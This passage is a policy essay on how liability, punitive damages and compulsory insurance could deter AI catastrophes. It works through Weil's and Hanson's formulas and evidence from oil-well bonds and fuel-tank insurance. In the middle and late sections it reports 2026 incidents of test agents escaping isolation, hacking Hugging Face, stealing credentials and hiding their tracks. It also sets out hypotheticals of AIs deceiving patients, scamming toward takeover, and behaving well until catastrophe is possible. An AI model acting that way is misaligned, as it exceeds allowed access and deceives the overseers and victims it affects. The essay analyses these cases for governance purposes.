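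American courts sometimes reason this way. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld awards to two guests bitten by bedbugs at a motel whose managers knew about the infestation. Each guest got $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Posner, who wrote the opinion, said the punitive damages would help keep the motel from profiting when it escaped a lawsuit.

Multiplying the damages for a catastrophe does nothing if the firm has no money left. Weil treats the catastrophe as a harm for which the firm will always escape liability, and adds the damages it would escape to those for smaller accidents that arise from the same risk. Unlike the bites to the motel's other guests, Weil's catastrophe has not happened, and he concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a risk that never came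 true.

A government could tax dangerous models when developers train them instead of waiting for an accident. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, told AXRP that he thinks a tax suits AI less well because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can measure the difference well at release. An accident gives a court evidence about a particular system. Damages also leave the developer to work out how to make its model safer, which Weil doubts Congress knows how to do.

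### Weil's formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates the punitive damages for one plaintiff as

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- **S** is the punitive damages that this plaintiff receives.
- **N** is the total uninsurable harm to expect from the developer's conduct, meaning the size of each such harm times its probability.
- **CP** is this plaintiff's compensatory damages.
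- **CT** is the total harm to expect from the same conduct in cases where victims can collect.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of that measure over all the harms for which victims can collect.

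The last fraction makes awards larger for accidents that more closely resemble the catastrophe. Suppose a model's agents break into other companies, with an EP of 1, and the model also makes billing errors in hospitals, with an EP of 0.2. If the two kinds of accident are equally frequent and equally costly, EA is 0.6. With an average award of $42.5 billion, the award would be about $71 billion for a break-in and $14 billion for a billing error.

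N depends on where uninsurable harm begins. In 2024 Weil believed that liability policies covered at most around $10 billion, though he assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his article. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance.

### The three-option example with a smaller accident

The hypothetical developer with $150 billion in assets chose to take no care, because it could lose at most $150 billion in a catastrophe that would cost others $1,000 billion. Suppose the model can also cause a $0.5 billion accident that, at every level of care, is 20 times as likely as the catastrophe.

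If the firm takes no care, the catastrophe has a 1% chance and would leave $850 billion unpaid, so N is $8.5 billion. CP is $0.5 billion and the smaller accident has a 20% chance, so CT is $0.1 billion, one-fifth of CP. There is only one kind of smaller accident, so EP equals EA. The award is therefore 5 × $8.5 billion, or $42.5 billion. Dividing the unpaid $850 billion by 20 gives the same answer, because the smaller accident is 20 times as likely as the catastrophe. The table shows costs in billions of dollars and ignores the small chance that both accidents happen.

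| Care | Cost of care | Chance of smaller accident | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Firm's cost, compensatory damages only | Firm's cost with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 1% | 10.10 | 1.60 | 10.10 |
| Partial | 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 6.05 | 1.80 | 6.05 |
| Full | 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 4.01 | 3.16 | 4.01 |

With punitive damages, the developer's expected cost equals society's at every level of care, so it chooses full care and stops releasing models whose benefits don't justify the risk. The method also works for catastrophes that would destroy the courts. In that case the whole $1,000 billion is unrecoverable, so the award rises to $50 billion, and the last column stays the same.

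A smaller award would also be enough. The developer takes full care if each accident costs it more than $17.5 billion in total, partial care if the total is between $2.5 billion and $17.5 billion, and no care if it is below $2.5 billion.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. If CT is actual harm, a developer in the example that took no care and had one accident would owe $8.5 billion in punitive damages instead of $42.5 billion. Because it has only a 20% chance of an accident, it would expect to pay a fifth of what it should, and it would choose partial care. Using actual harm works only if some accident is almost certain to happen before the catastrophe.

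### When the firm cannot pay the punitive damages either

If the smaller accident is only 5 times as likely as the catastrophe, the award is $170 billion, which is more than the developer has. The developer still takes full care, because the award makes it six times as likely to lose everything. If the smaller accident is less than about 2.3 times as likely as the catastrophe, the developer takes only partial care. A developer with $10 billion would take full care only if smaller accidents were at least 49 times as likely as the catastrophe.

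With smaller accidents 20 times as likely as the catastrophe, the award still exceeds the $150 billion the developer can pay if the catastrophe would cost more than about $3.1 trillion. An epidemic that kills a million people would cost $13.7 trillion, so the award would be about $680 billion. The developer would then expect to pay about 23% of the harm it risks, up from about 1% without punitive damages. It would still spend too little on care, because the last dollar it spent would prevent about $4 of harm. Punitive damages can draw on a firm's assets in many small accidents, but they don't increase those assets, so Weil combines the proposal with compulsory insurance.

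### Hanson's simpler rule

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar proposal in 2023, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson thought this less likely than some of his readers did, and wanted a policy that would help greatly if the danger was real and do little harm if it was not. He expected many near misses for every such catastrophe, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. He reasoned that owners would work harder to avoid the worst case if they had to pay more for closer misses.

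Hanson would make owners strictly liable, as the law does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and require insurance. The damages would be

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

H is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose the values of M (above 0) and F (above 1). N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property, or its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

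If M is $0.1 billion, F is 2, and five conditions contributed to the $0.5 billion accident, the developer owes $19.2 billion, enough to make it take full care. With four conditions, it owes $9.6 billion and takes only partial care. Hanson's rule is easier to apply because juries don't have to estimate the chance of extinction. But the award depends heavily on F, which is unrelated to the size of the risk, and on yes-or-no questions that may have no clear answer.

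Weil objects that weighting the eight conditions equally is arbitrary and that juries would still have a lot of discretion when a system was only "sorta kinda self-improving". He would welcome a formula that came closer to the true risk and used quantities a jury could estimate, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet. He notes that a legislature could require juries to follow such a formula.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see Hanson's regime helping if countries enforced it worldwide. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, first interpreted the regime as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but later favored it over a pause.

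### Catastrophes without warning accidents

Both proposals depend on smaller accidents. Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and a few hundred suffer health problems and sue. He also imagines an AI that scams people to gather resources for a takeover but is shut down before it can attempt one. In both cases the AI reveals its bad behaviour while a court can still deal with the harm, and its developer could not have been confident that this would happen.

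A more capable system might behave well until it could succeed at causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe might also come from one person who uses a model to make a pathogen, without any smaller outbreaks beforehand. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.

Weil accepts much of this. He says punitive damages work only if managers expect smaller accidents, and that in principle a developer that feared the damages enough might avoid every accident and never pay anything. He also thinks that even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version probably would, and a developer can't be sure which version it has built. But he agrees that damages won't deter catastrophes that managers expect to come without warning, and that other policies would have to deal with them.

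A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, which Weil calls a "failure mode I'm worried about". Suppose the developer in the example can spend $1 billion on a filter that stops every smaller accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. With the filter and no other care, it would face no punitive damages and its expected cost would be $2.5 billion, compared with $4.01 billion for full care. It would therefore buy the filter, and society would still face $10 billion in expected harm from the catastrophe.

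A filter that stopped nine in ten accidents would not be worth buying, because each remaining accident would bring ten times the punitive damages. That would be enough to exhaust the developer's assets, so the developer's expected cost would be $5.5 billion. Weil designed the formula so that if a developer reduces CT without reducing N, the same total charge is spread over fewer cases.

Weil relies on EP and EA to limit the problem, but they only partly succeed. He wrote in his summary that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the cheapest measures against an accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. But the formula compares each accident with the average. If every accident has an EP of 0.2, EA is also 0.2, the last fraction is 1, and the developer owes the full amount. The formula still works if juries estimate N well, because a developer that cannot prevent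 every accident can lower its expected bill only by lowering the real risk. If juries use one rough figure for every developer, lowering the real risk doesn't reduce the bill, and the developer can avoid it only by preventing every accident.

### Putting a number on a tiny probability

Juries already estimate compensatory damages, but to estimate N they would also have to judge the chance of something that has never happened. Weil suggests basing this estimate on tests of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so, and the chance that it would if it were capable. If a model has a 10% chance of being able to help start an epidemic that costs $13.7 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if it can, that adds $1.37 billion to N. The sum over all the scenarios tested is a lower bound, because testers will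 not think of everything.

The second probability is much harder to measure than the first. A tester who runs 3,000 trials and sees no dangerous behaviour can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million trials, and the trials would have to resemble the situations in which the danger arises. The plaintiff's expert could defend a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the developer's expert a rate of 1 in a million, and the resulting awards would differ by a factor of a thousand.

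Weil would have juries estimate the risk that a reasonable person would have seen at the time of training or release, and hindsight could distort that estimate too. The evidence on hindsight is disputed. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that it makes juries poor at setting punitive damages, but Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticised their case for changing the system. Experiments with mock jurors have also found that punitive awards are erratic and that deliberation makes them larger and more variable.

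Trout predicts that courts' estimates will be ad hoc and vary widely. Weil thinks juries only have to be right on average, because a developer responds to the payment it expects. That reasoning fails for a judgment-proof developer, which can't pay the largest awards. Suppose nine juries in ten award no punitive damages and the tenth awards $425 billion. The average award is still $42.5 billion, but the developer can pay at most $150 billion, so an accident costs it only about $15 billion on average. It therefore goes back to partial care.

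Trout also doubts that such an indirect signal would lead developers to invest in safety, because good lawyers might be a safer investment. If a $1 billion legal team could defeat nine claims in ten, an accident would cost the developer in the example about $5.8 billion on average, and it would again take only partial care. Trout would rather have the government charge a fee before each training run. Weil's general answer to doubts about estimation is that regulators need to know even more than juries, because they must decide both how large the risk is and what developers should do about it.

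Another difficulty is that wrongful death law in almost every American state lets survivors sue for their own losses, but lets nobody sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would award no damages for a quick and painless extinction, because there would be no survivors. Weil doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to apply the rule this way, but he wants states to change it because it also undervalues deaths in smaller disasters.

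### The legal limits on punitive damages

In the example, the punitive damages are 85 times the compensatory damages. Calandrillo (2012) explains that the US Supreme Court presumes a ratio above about ten to one violates the constitutional right to due process, and criticises the limit as arbitrary. A ten-to-one limit would cut the punitive award from $42.5 billion to $5 billion. The developer would still take partial care, but full care would require a ratio of at least 34 to 1. The motel's ratio was 37 to 1, but courts have been more willing to accept high ratios when the compensation is only a few thousand dollars.

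In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would have to be far higher. If 300 patients each won $1 million and the system had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, the punitive damages would be about $110 billion, or 367 times the compensation.

In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court let stand a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts as potential harm. Nearly all the harm from an extinction would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

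Plaintiffs must also show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, so strict liability alone would not make them available. Calandrillo and Weil both think this requirement makes little sense for deterrence, because careful injurers can escape liability too. But the law has other purposes, and many judges see punitive damages as society's condemnation of outrageous behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages are a good way to punish companies, since shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees who were to blame. That matters less for Weil, who wants shareholders to bear the cost so that they demand more safety.

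Trout also objects that the proposal would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way, might violate due process, and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil doesn't expect courts to make the change on their own. He notes that they haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's more modest advice either, and that they could not easily make an exception for AI alone. A state legislature could make one, and a statute would warn developers in advance, which he thinks might satisfy much of the due process concern. It is less clear that a warning would solve the problem in *Philip Morris*.

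Weil says that when legislatures reform liability, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that a crisis would lead lawmakers to consider banning or pausing AI development, and that making companies pay for the risks they take would then look moderate. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine his punitive damages proposal with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

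### What followed the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Agents from the same company got into four other services, and Anthropic found three unrelated cases of its own, according to Fortune (2026). These are the kind of accident Weil had in mind, because the agents did something their developer says it never intended and people found out while the damage was still small. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

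Hugging Face was the main victim, but the known damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to the test, and that it had found no effect on other customer-facing material. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing, but did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

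The first lawsuit came from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The agents had not broken into the group's computers. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group claimed it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other companies' systems and change how OpenAI develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

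California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair business practices. The company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but, according to the complaint, told investigators about more than 80. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

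California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that both named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement about safety separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in such penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on them, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has paid any victim.

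The recklessness requirement might not have stopped Hugging Face from claiming punitive damages. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. If Hugging Face could prove these allegations by clear and convincing evidence, it might show the conscious disregard for others' safety that California law requires.

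The amount would have been a bigger obstacle. Suppose a court accepted that the harm was $100 million, though nobody has shown this. A ten-to-one limit would allow $1 billion in punitive damages. Under Hanson's rule, with M at $100 million and F at 2, the award would depend on how many of his conditions the court found. The agents acted on their own, reportedly stole credentials and tried to cover their tracks, and the state alleges poor monitoring. A court could also find that they had a wide range of abilities and had fought their owner for control. Four conditions would give $3.2 billion, and six would give $12.8 billion. Weil's formula could give anything from a trivial sum to more than $100 billion, depending on what chance of catastrophe the jury assigned to an experimental model that few outsiders had examined.

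Punitive damages also require a victim to sue, and companies that work with AI developers may prefer a private deal. Weil's proposal would make such deals less attractive, because a company that could win billions would be unlikely to settle for $100 million in computing. However, Weil has suggested that some of the punitive damages should go to someone other than the plaintiff, and Hanson later added that part of the payment should go to a much wider group than the victims. The more of the award that goes to others, the less reason a company like Hugging Face has to sue.

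## Requiring insurance or minimum assets

Weil's punitive damages work poorly against a developer with few assets. A financial responsibility requirement addresses that shortage by making a firm hold a set amount of assets, post a bond or buy insurance before it takes the risk.

The Hamilton Project (2023) notes that the US Bureau of Land Management has required natural gas producers on public land to post a bond since the 1920s. Most companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, and bankruptcy protects them from much of the cost of an accident.

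### Minimum assets

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) assumes that the state can see how much a person owns but not how careful he is or how much he gains from the activity. In this model, a minimum asset requirement keeps out the poorest people, who would take the least care and would most often go ahead when the activity isn't worth its risk. Average care improves because the least careful leave, but those who stay don't become more careful, since they have the same amount to lose as before.

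A minimum-asset rule also excludes people whose activity is worth more than it costs society, even though they take too little care. In the AI example, a developer with $450 billion in assets takes partial care, and its release costs society $6 billion. If the release is worth $20 billion, requiring $500 billion in assets prevents a net gain of $14 billion.

The best minimum is always lower than the harm, because a developer with assets just short of the harm behaves almost exactly as it should. Barring it prevents very little damage and loses whatever good it would have done. Shavell also shows that a minimum is worth having only if the average activity is worth less than the harm it would be expected to cause with no care at all. In the example, that expected harm is $10 billion, from a 1% chance of $1,000 billion in harm. For an epidemic costing $13.7 trillion, the same 1% chance gives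 $137 billion, and few releases are worth that much.

Real firms can raise money to meet a minimum asset requirement. Shavell points to a 1995 model by Pitchford in which owners respond by putting in more capital, and the firm then takes more care. If the $150 billion developer raised another $400 billion, it would go from taking no care to taking full care. But the money has to stay in the company. Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its cash, so a regulator would have to decide how much of that cash counts toward the minimum.

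### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm answerable for more than it owns. Suppose the law requires the developer with $150 billion to insure against the whole $1,000 billion harm, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium is $10 billion with no care, $5 billion with partial care and $1 billion with full care. Adding the cost of care brings the developer's totals to $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion, the same as the costs to society. The developer therefore chooses full care, which has the lowest total.

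If the insurer can't observe care, it has to charge the same premium however careful the developer is. The developer pays no more for being careless, so it takes no care. The insurer expects this and charges $10 billion. A developer with $600 billion would also take no care once insured, although it would have taken full care uninsured.

Most of the American statutes Shavell examined are less drastic because they let a firm count its own assets towards the required amount and insure only the shortfall. Under such a rule, the $600 billion developer would buy about $400 billion of cover and keep its own money at risk.

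| Rule | Care by a firm with $150 billion | Care by a firm with $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | None | Full |
| Minimum assets of $500 billion | Barred from releasing | Full |
| Insurance for the whole harm, insurer sees care | Full | Full |
| Insurance for the whole harm, insurer cannot see care | None | None |
| Own assets count, insurer cannot see care | None | Full |

Requiring insurance improves the decision whether to release a model, even if the insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes. Without insurance, the $150 billion developer would release any model worth more than $1.5 billion to it. With insurance, the release costs it $10 billion, so it holds back models that aren't worth their risk.

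Compulsory insurance also excludes fewer people than a minimum-asset rule. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. The activity is worth 15 to a third of people and 5 to the rest, so only the first group should take part. Requiring assets of at least 50 discourages the second group but bars anyone in the first group with less than 50. Requiring insurance for the full 100 costs everyone 10. This also discourages the second group, and anyone with at least 10 can afford it.

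Paying an insurance premium can reduce a firm's incentive to take care, because it leaves the firm with less to lose. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 faces a $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for partial cover. An accident would bankrupt him with or without the insurance, but after paying the premium he has only $170,000 to lose. This effect is small for a rare catastrophe. The $600 billion developer would pay about $0.4 billion for its $400 billion of cover, which barely reduces the assets it has at stake.

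Shavell concludes that requiring insurance is better than requiring minimum assets when insurers can observe care, and that either may be better when they can't. The case for insurance is stronger for companies because they can borrow against future profits to pay the premium, so the requirement is less likely to exclude a firm whose activity is worthwhile. The case is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere if they understand the risk, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the firm.

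### What an insurer can do about carelessness

An insurer doesn't have to measure care perfectly to make full care worthwhile for the developer. Going from partial to full care costs the developer $2 billion and cuts expected harm by $4 billion, so a premium discount that reflected a little more than half of that reduction would be enough.

An insurer that can't observe how much care a firm takes can require a **deductible**, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself. In the example, only a deductible above $500 billion would produce full care. The $600 billion developer could pay that, but the $150 billion developer could not. Since a deductible can't exceed what the firm owns, it can at most preserve the care the firm would take without insurance.

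**Exclusions** are losses for which the insurer won't pay. Suppose an insurer charges the $150 billion developer $1 billion on condition that it takes full care, and may refuse to pay if it can prove afterwards that the developer didn't. Taking full care costs the developer $4 billion, while taking less costs it the $1 billion premium plus a 1% chance of losing everything else, about $2.5 billion in all, so it takes less. The exclusion gives a developer reason to take full care only if it has more than about $400 billion, the same threshold as under negligence. An exclusion can also leave victims with nothing, but a legislature could require the insurer to pay them anyway and then recover what it can from the developer.

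Inspections help because they happen before the accident, when the insurer can still raise the premium or refuse cover. If insurance is compulsory, a developer that nobody will insure can't release its model, so insurers in effect license releases. The $150 billion developer would take full care to avoid being refused cover, if the release was worth enough to it. Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, the threat of refusal doesn't depend on how much money the developer has, but it does require the insurer to know what to look for and have a reason to care what it finds.

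A firm that sells a bond pays the state if the operator fails to do what the operator promised, then tries to recover the money from the operator. These firms often ask oil operators for collateral worth half the bond or more, which makes a bond work partly like an asset requirement.

### Texas oil and gas

In 2002, Texas began requiring all oil and gas operators to post bonds. The bonds were small, starting at $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells, and were meant mainly to ensure that operators plugged their old wells. An unplugged well can leak into groundwater, and if its owner goes bankrupt, the state has to deal with it.

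Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared operators that already had a bond with others that didn't yet need one. He could do this because Texas phased in the rule, requiring each operator to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator, the Texas Railroad Commission, had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule would reach them.

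Many small operators left the industry when Texas phased in the rule. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 14.9% of all operators left that year, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The share rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth, which earned less than about $27,000 a year, and stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. Exits did not jump in neighbouring Louisiana, and using operators there as a comparison group gives a similar increase in Texas exits.

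The smallest 80% of operators also cut their output by about 5%. Much of the production moved to other operators instead of stopping. Among the smaller operators, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. The high-cost production that did stop may have been worth less than the damage it risked.

The environmental results improved by much more than 5%. Operators leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and that number fell to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, measured from when the legislature passed the law in June 2001. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% compared with Louisiana. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower had only statewide totals and couldn't match each blowout to an operator.

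He also roughly estimates that each abandoned well causes about $120,000 of damage, nearly all from polluted groundwater. At that value, 13 fewer wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year. He warns that the estimate rests on many strong assumptions.

These results fit both of Shavell's mechanisms. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The drillers with the worst records left, and small drillers committed fewer violations. The effect of better practice is hard to separate from the effect of worse operators leaving. Boomhower calls such requirements "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries" in UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*.

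### Underground fuel tanks

Evidence from petrol stations bears more directly on whether insurers make firms careful. A leaking underground tank can pollute drinking water, and a small station may be worth less than the clean-up costs. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can succeed where two other policies did poorly. Fines after a leak had limited effect because small firms could escape them through bankruptcy. Firms ignored rules requiring safer practices because regulators couldn't afford to monitor every station.

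In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to buy at least $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund with similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same price, however likely the tank was to leak. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising its petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to buy insurance from private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likelier to leak.

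*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared individual gas stations in Michigan with those in surrounding states over 14 years. After Michigan switched to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other states. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved around $400 million, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. Insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked.

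The comparison closely matches Shavell's two cases. Owners had cover before and after the change, but only the private insurers based premiums on how careful owners were. The study also avoids a common problem in insurance research, that risky firms may be more likely to buy insurance. A state fund was cheaper for careful and careless owners alike, so owners bought private cover only where no fund existed. Michigan had expected a worse leak problem than its neighbours, so leaks were unlikely to have fallen faster there without the change.

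The study doesn't measure how many stations closed because they couldn't afford insurance, so it is less informative than the Texas study about the cost of excluding small firms. It also can't show what would have happened without any cover, since federal law required cover throughout.

### Applying this to a risk with no loss record

Insurers of fuel tanks can quickly learn which kinds of tank leak and how much a double wall helps, because American tanks have about 6,300 new leaks a year. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and one would be slow to appear. If careless developers had a 1% chance of catastrophe per release and careful ones 0.1%, the chance of 50 releases without a catastrophe would be 60% for careless developers and 95% for careful ones. An insurer that saw no catastrophe would therefore learn very little about which kind it was insuring.

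Care is also harder to observe in AI development. An inspector can tell a bare steel tank from a fibreglass one, and could check some comparable things at an AI developer, such as who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether the company has practised shutting the model down, and whether it released the model in stages. But much of the rest depends on staff judgement, which leaves little to inspect.

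Insurers could still learn from smaller accidents, such as the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, when setting premiums. A developer that kept its agents properly isolated might deserve a discount. But this evidence helps with catastrophic risk only if the precautions that reduce the risk of smaller accidents also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The same assumption limits Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

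The Texas result depended on better operators being ready to take over the leases. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and the largest don't clearly have better safety records, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were behind the intrusions. A requirement that drove out smaller developers might therefore reduce competition without moving the work to safer companies. It could still help with the many small firms that adapt other companies' models, since those firms are more like the Texas drillers.

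The amounts of cover are different too. A $1 million tank policy was eight times the average clean-up cost. A $20 billion policy, about the most Trout thought insurers would sell one developer, would cover only 2% of the harm in the AI example. For the $150 billion developer, it would raise the total at stake to $170 billion, below the $200 billion at which the developer starts to take even partial care. If the insurer could influence the developer only through the price of the policy, the developer would need about $350 billion of cover before it took full care.

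### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

A single minimum for every AI developer would be either too low for the most capable models or too high for ordinary ones. Weil wants the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

A legislature might, for example, require no cover for a model that can't help with any serious attack, $20 billion for one that can break into well-defended networks, and several hundred billion for one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer would test the model before release to determine the required amount. The insurer would then set the price based on how likely it judged the harm to be, given the developer's safeguards. Two developers with equally capable models would need the same cover, but the one with better safeguards would pay less.

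The size of the requirement then depends only on what a model can do, which is the easier of the two things Weil asks testers to estimate. Scaling the required insurance to capability also partly addresses Shavell's concern about shutting out poor firms, because a university group that releases a weak model would need little or no insurance.

But the scheme gives developers a reason to test their models less rigorously. In the example, each extra $500 billion of cover costs a careful developer $0.5 billion and a careless one $5 billion, so the careless developer gains more from a low score. An independent party would have to run or check the tests. The thresholds would also need regular revision, since a capability that is alarming one year may be common in free models the next.

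Copies of an open-weight model may do harm years after the developer has stopped paying premiums or closed down. The requirement would have to cover that harm too, and insurers would find it harder to price.

Weil's combination also conflicts with a rule against insuring punitive damages, which many US states, including California and New York, apply in some form. These states reason that a punishment should hurt the wrongdoer. Shavell mentions a related argument that barring insurance altogether can make firms more careful if their owners dislike risk. But the rule works badly when the developer is judgment-proof. If the policy pays only the $0.5 billion in compensation, the $42.5 billion punitive award still falls on a developer that may have only $10 billion. A state that wanted Weil's damages to work against poorer developers would have to let insurers pay them, and then rely on insurers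 to charge careless developers higher premiums.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Some people hope that insurance could replace liability. A 2025 draft report by a group advising California on frontier AI suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies take account of the harm they cause to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) object in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance does this only if companies can be held liable, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it.

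A compulsory policy has the same weakness, because an insurer that expects few successful claims charges little, even if the danger is great. Weil and Arnold write that few claims might succeed because of gaps in the law, statutory safe harbours, federal laws that override state ones, and poor enforcement.

In the example, suppose the $150 billion developer is fully insured by an insurer that can observe how much care it takes, but victims can recover only a tenth of their losses. The premium is then $1 billion with no care, $0.5 billion with partial care and $0.1 billion with full care. Full care costs $3 billion but saves only $0.9 billion in premiums, so the developer takes none. It would take full care only if victims could expect to recover at least half their losses. A liability shield like the one in the Illinois bill would therefore weaken insurance as well as lawsuits.

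Insurance and bonds can also cover liabilities that don't come from a victim's lawsuit. Texas can collect on a bond when an operator fails to plug a well, and tank insurance pays for clean-ups that federal rules require. An AI law could similarly make a developer's policy or bond pay out if the developer failed to report an incident or lost control of an agent, without anyone having to prove how much harm resulted. That would avoid some of the difficulty of tracing harm. Someone would still have to set the payout for each failure, and for a near miss that requires almost the same estimate Weil wants juries to make.

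### No general duty to insure AI

No jurisdiction appears to require developers of general-purpose AI to carry liability insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish or follow safety plans and report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires some of the bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry insurance, but not the companies that develop those systems. The new EU product liability directive makes manufacturers liable but does not require them to carry insurance.

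In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left that requirement out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, promising only to review the need for insurance later. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

Insurance requirements apply to AI when it is used in activities that already required insurance, such as driving. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to have insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million. Companies that test frontier models have no equivalent duty, even if the models can use the internet.

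## Whether insurers can cover and police AI catastrophes

A law can require a developer to buy insurance but can't make insurers sell it. If a legislature demanded $500 billion of cover before a release and no insurer offered that much, the requirement would amount to a ban on the release.

### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a risk can be insured, condensed from eight that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Losses should happen by chance. The insurer should be able to estimate their likelihood and size. Clients' losses should be independent of one another. The worst possible loss should have a limit. Insurer and client should be able to agree on a premium. Clients should not cause losses on purpose or become careless because they have cover.

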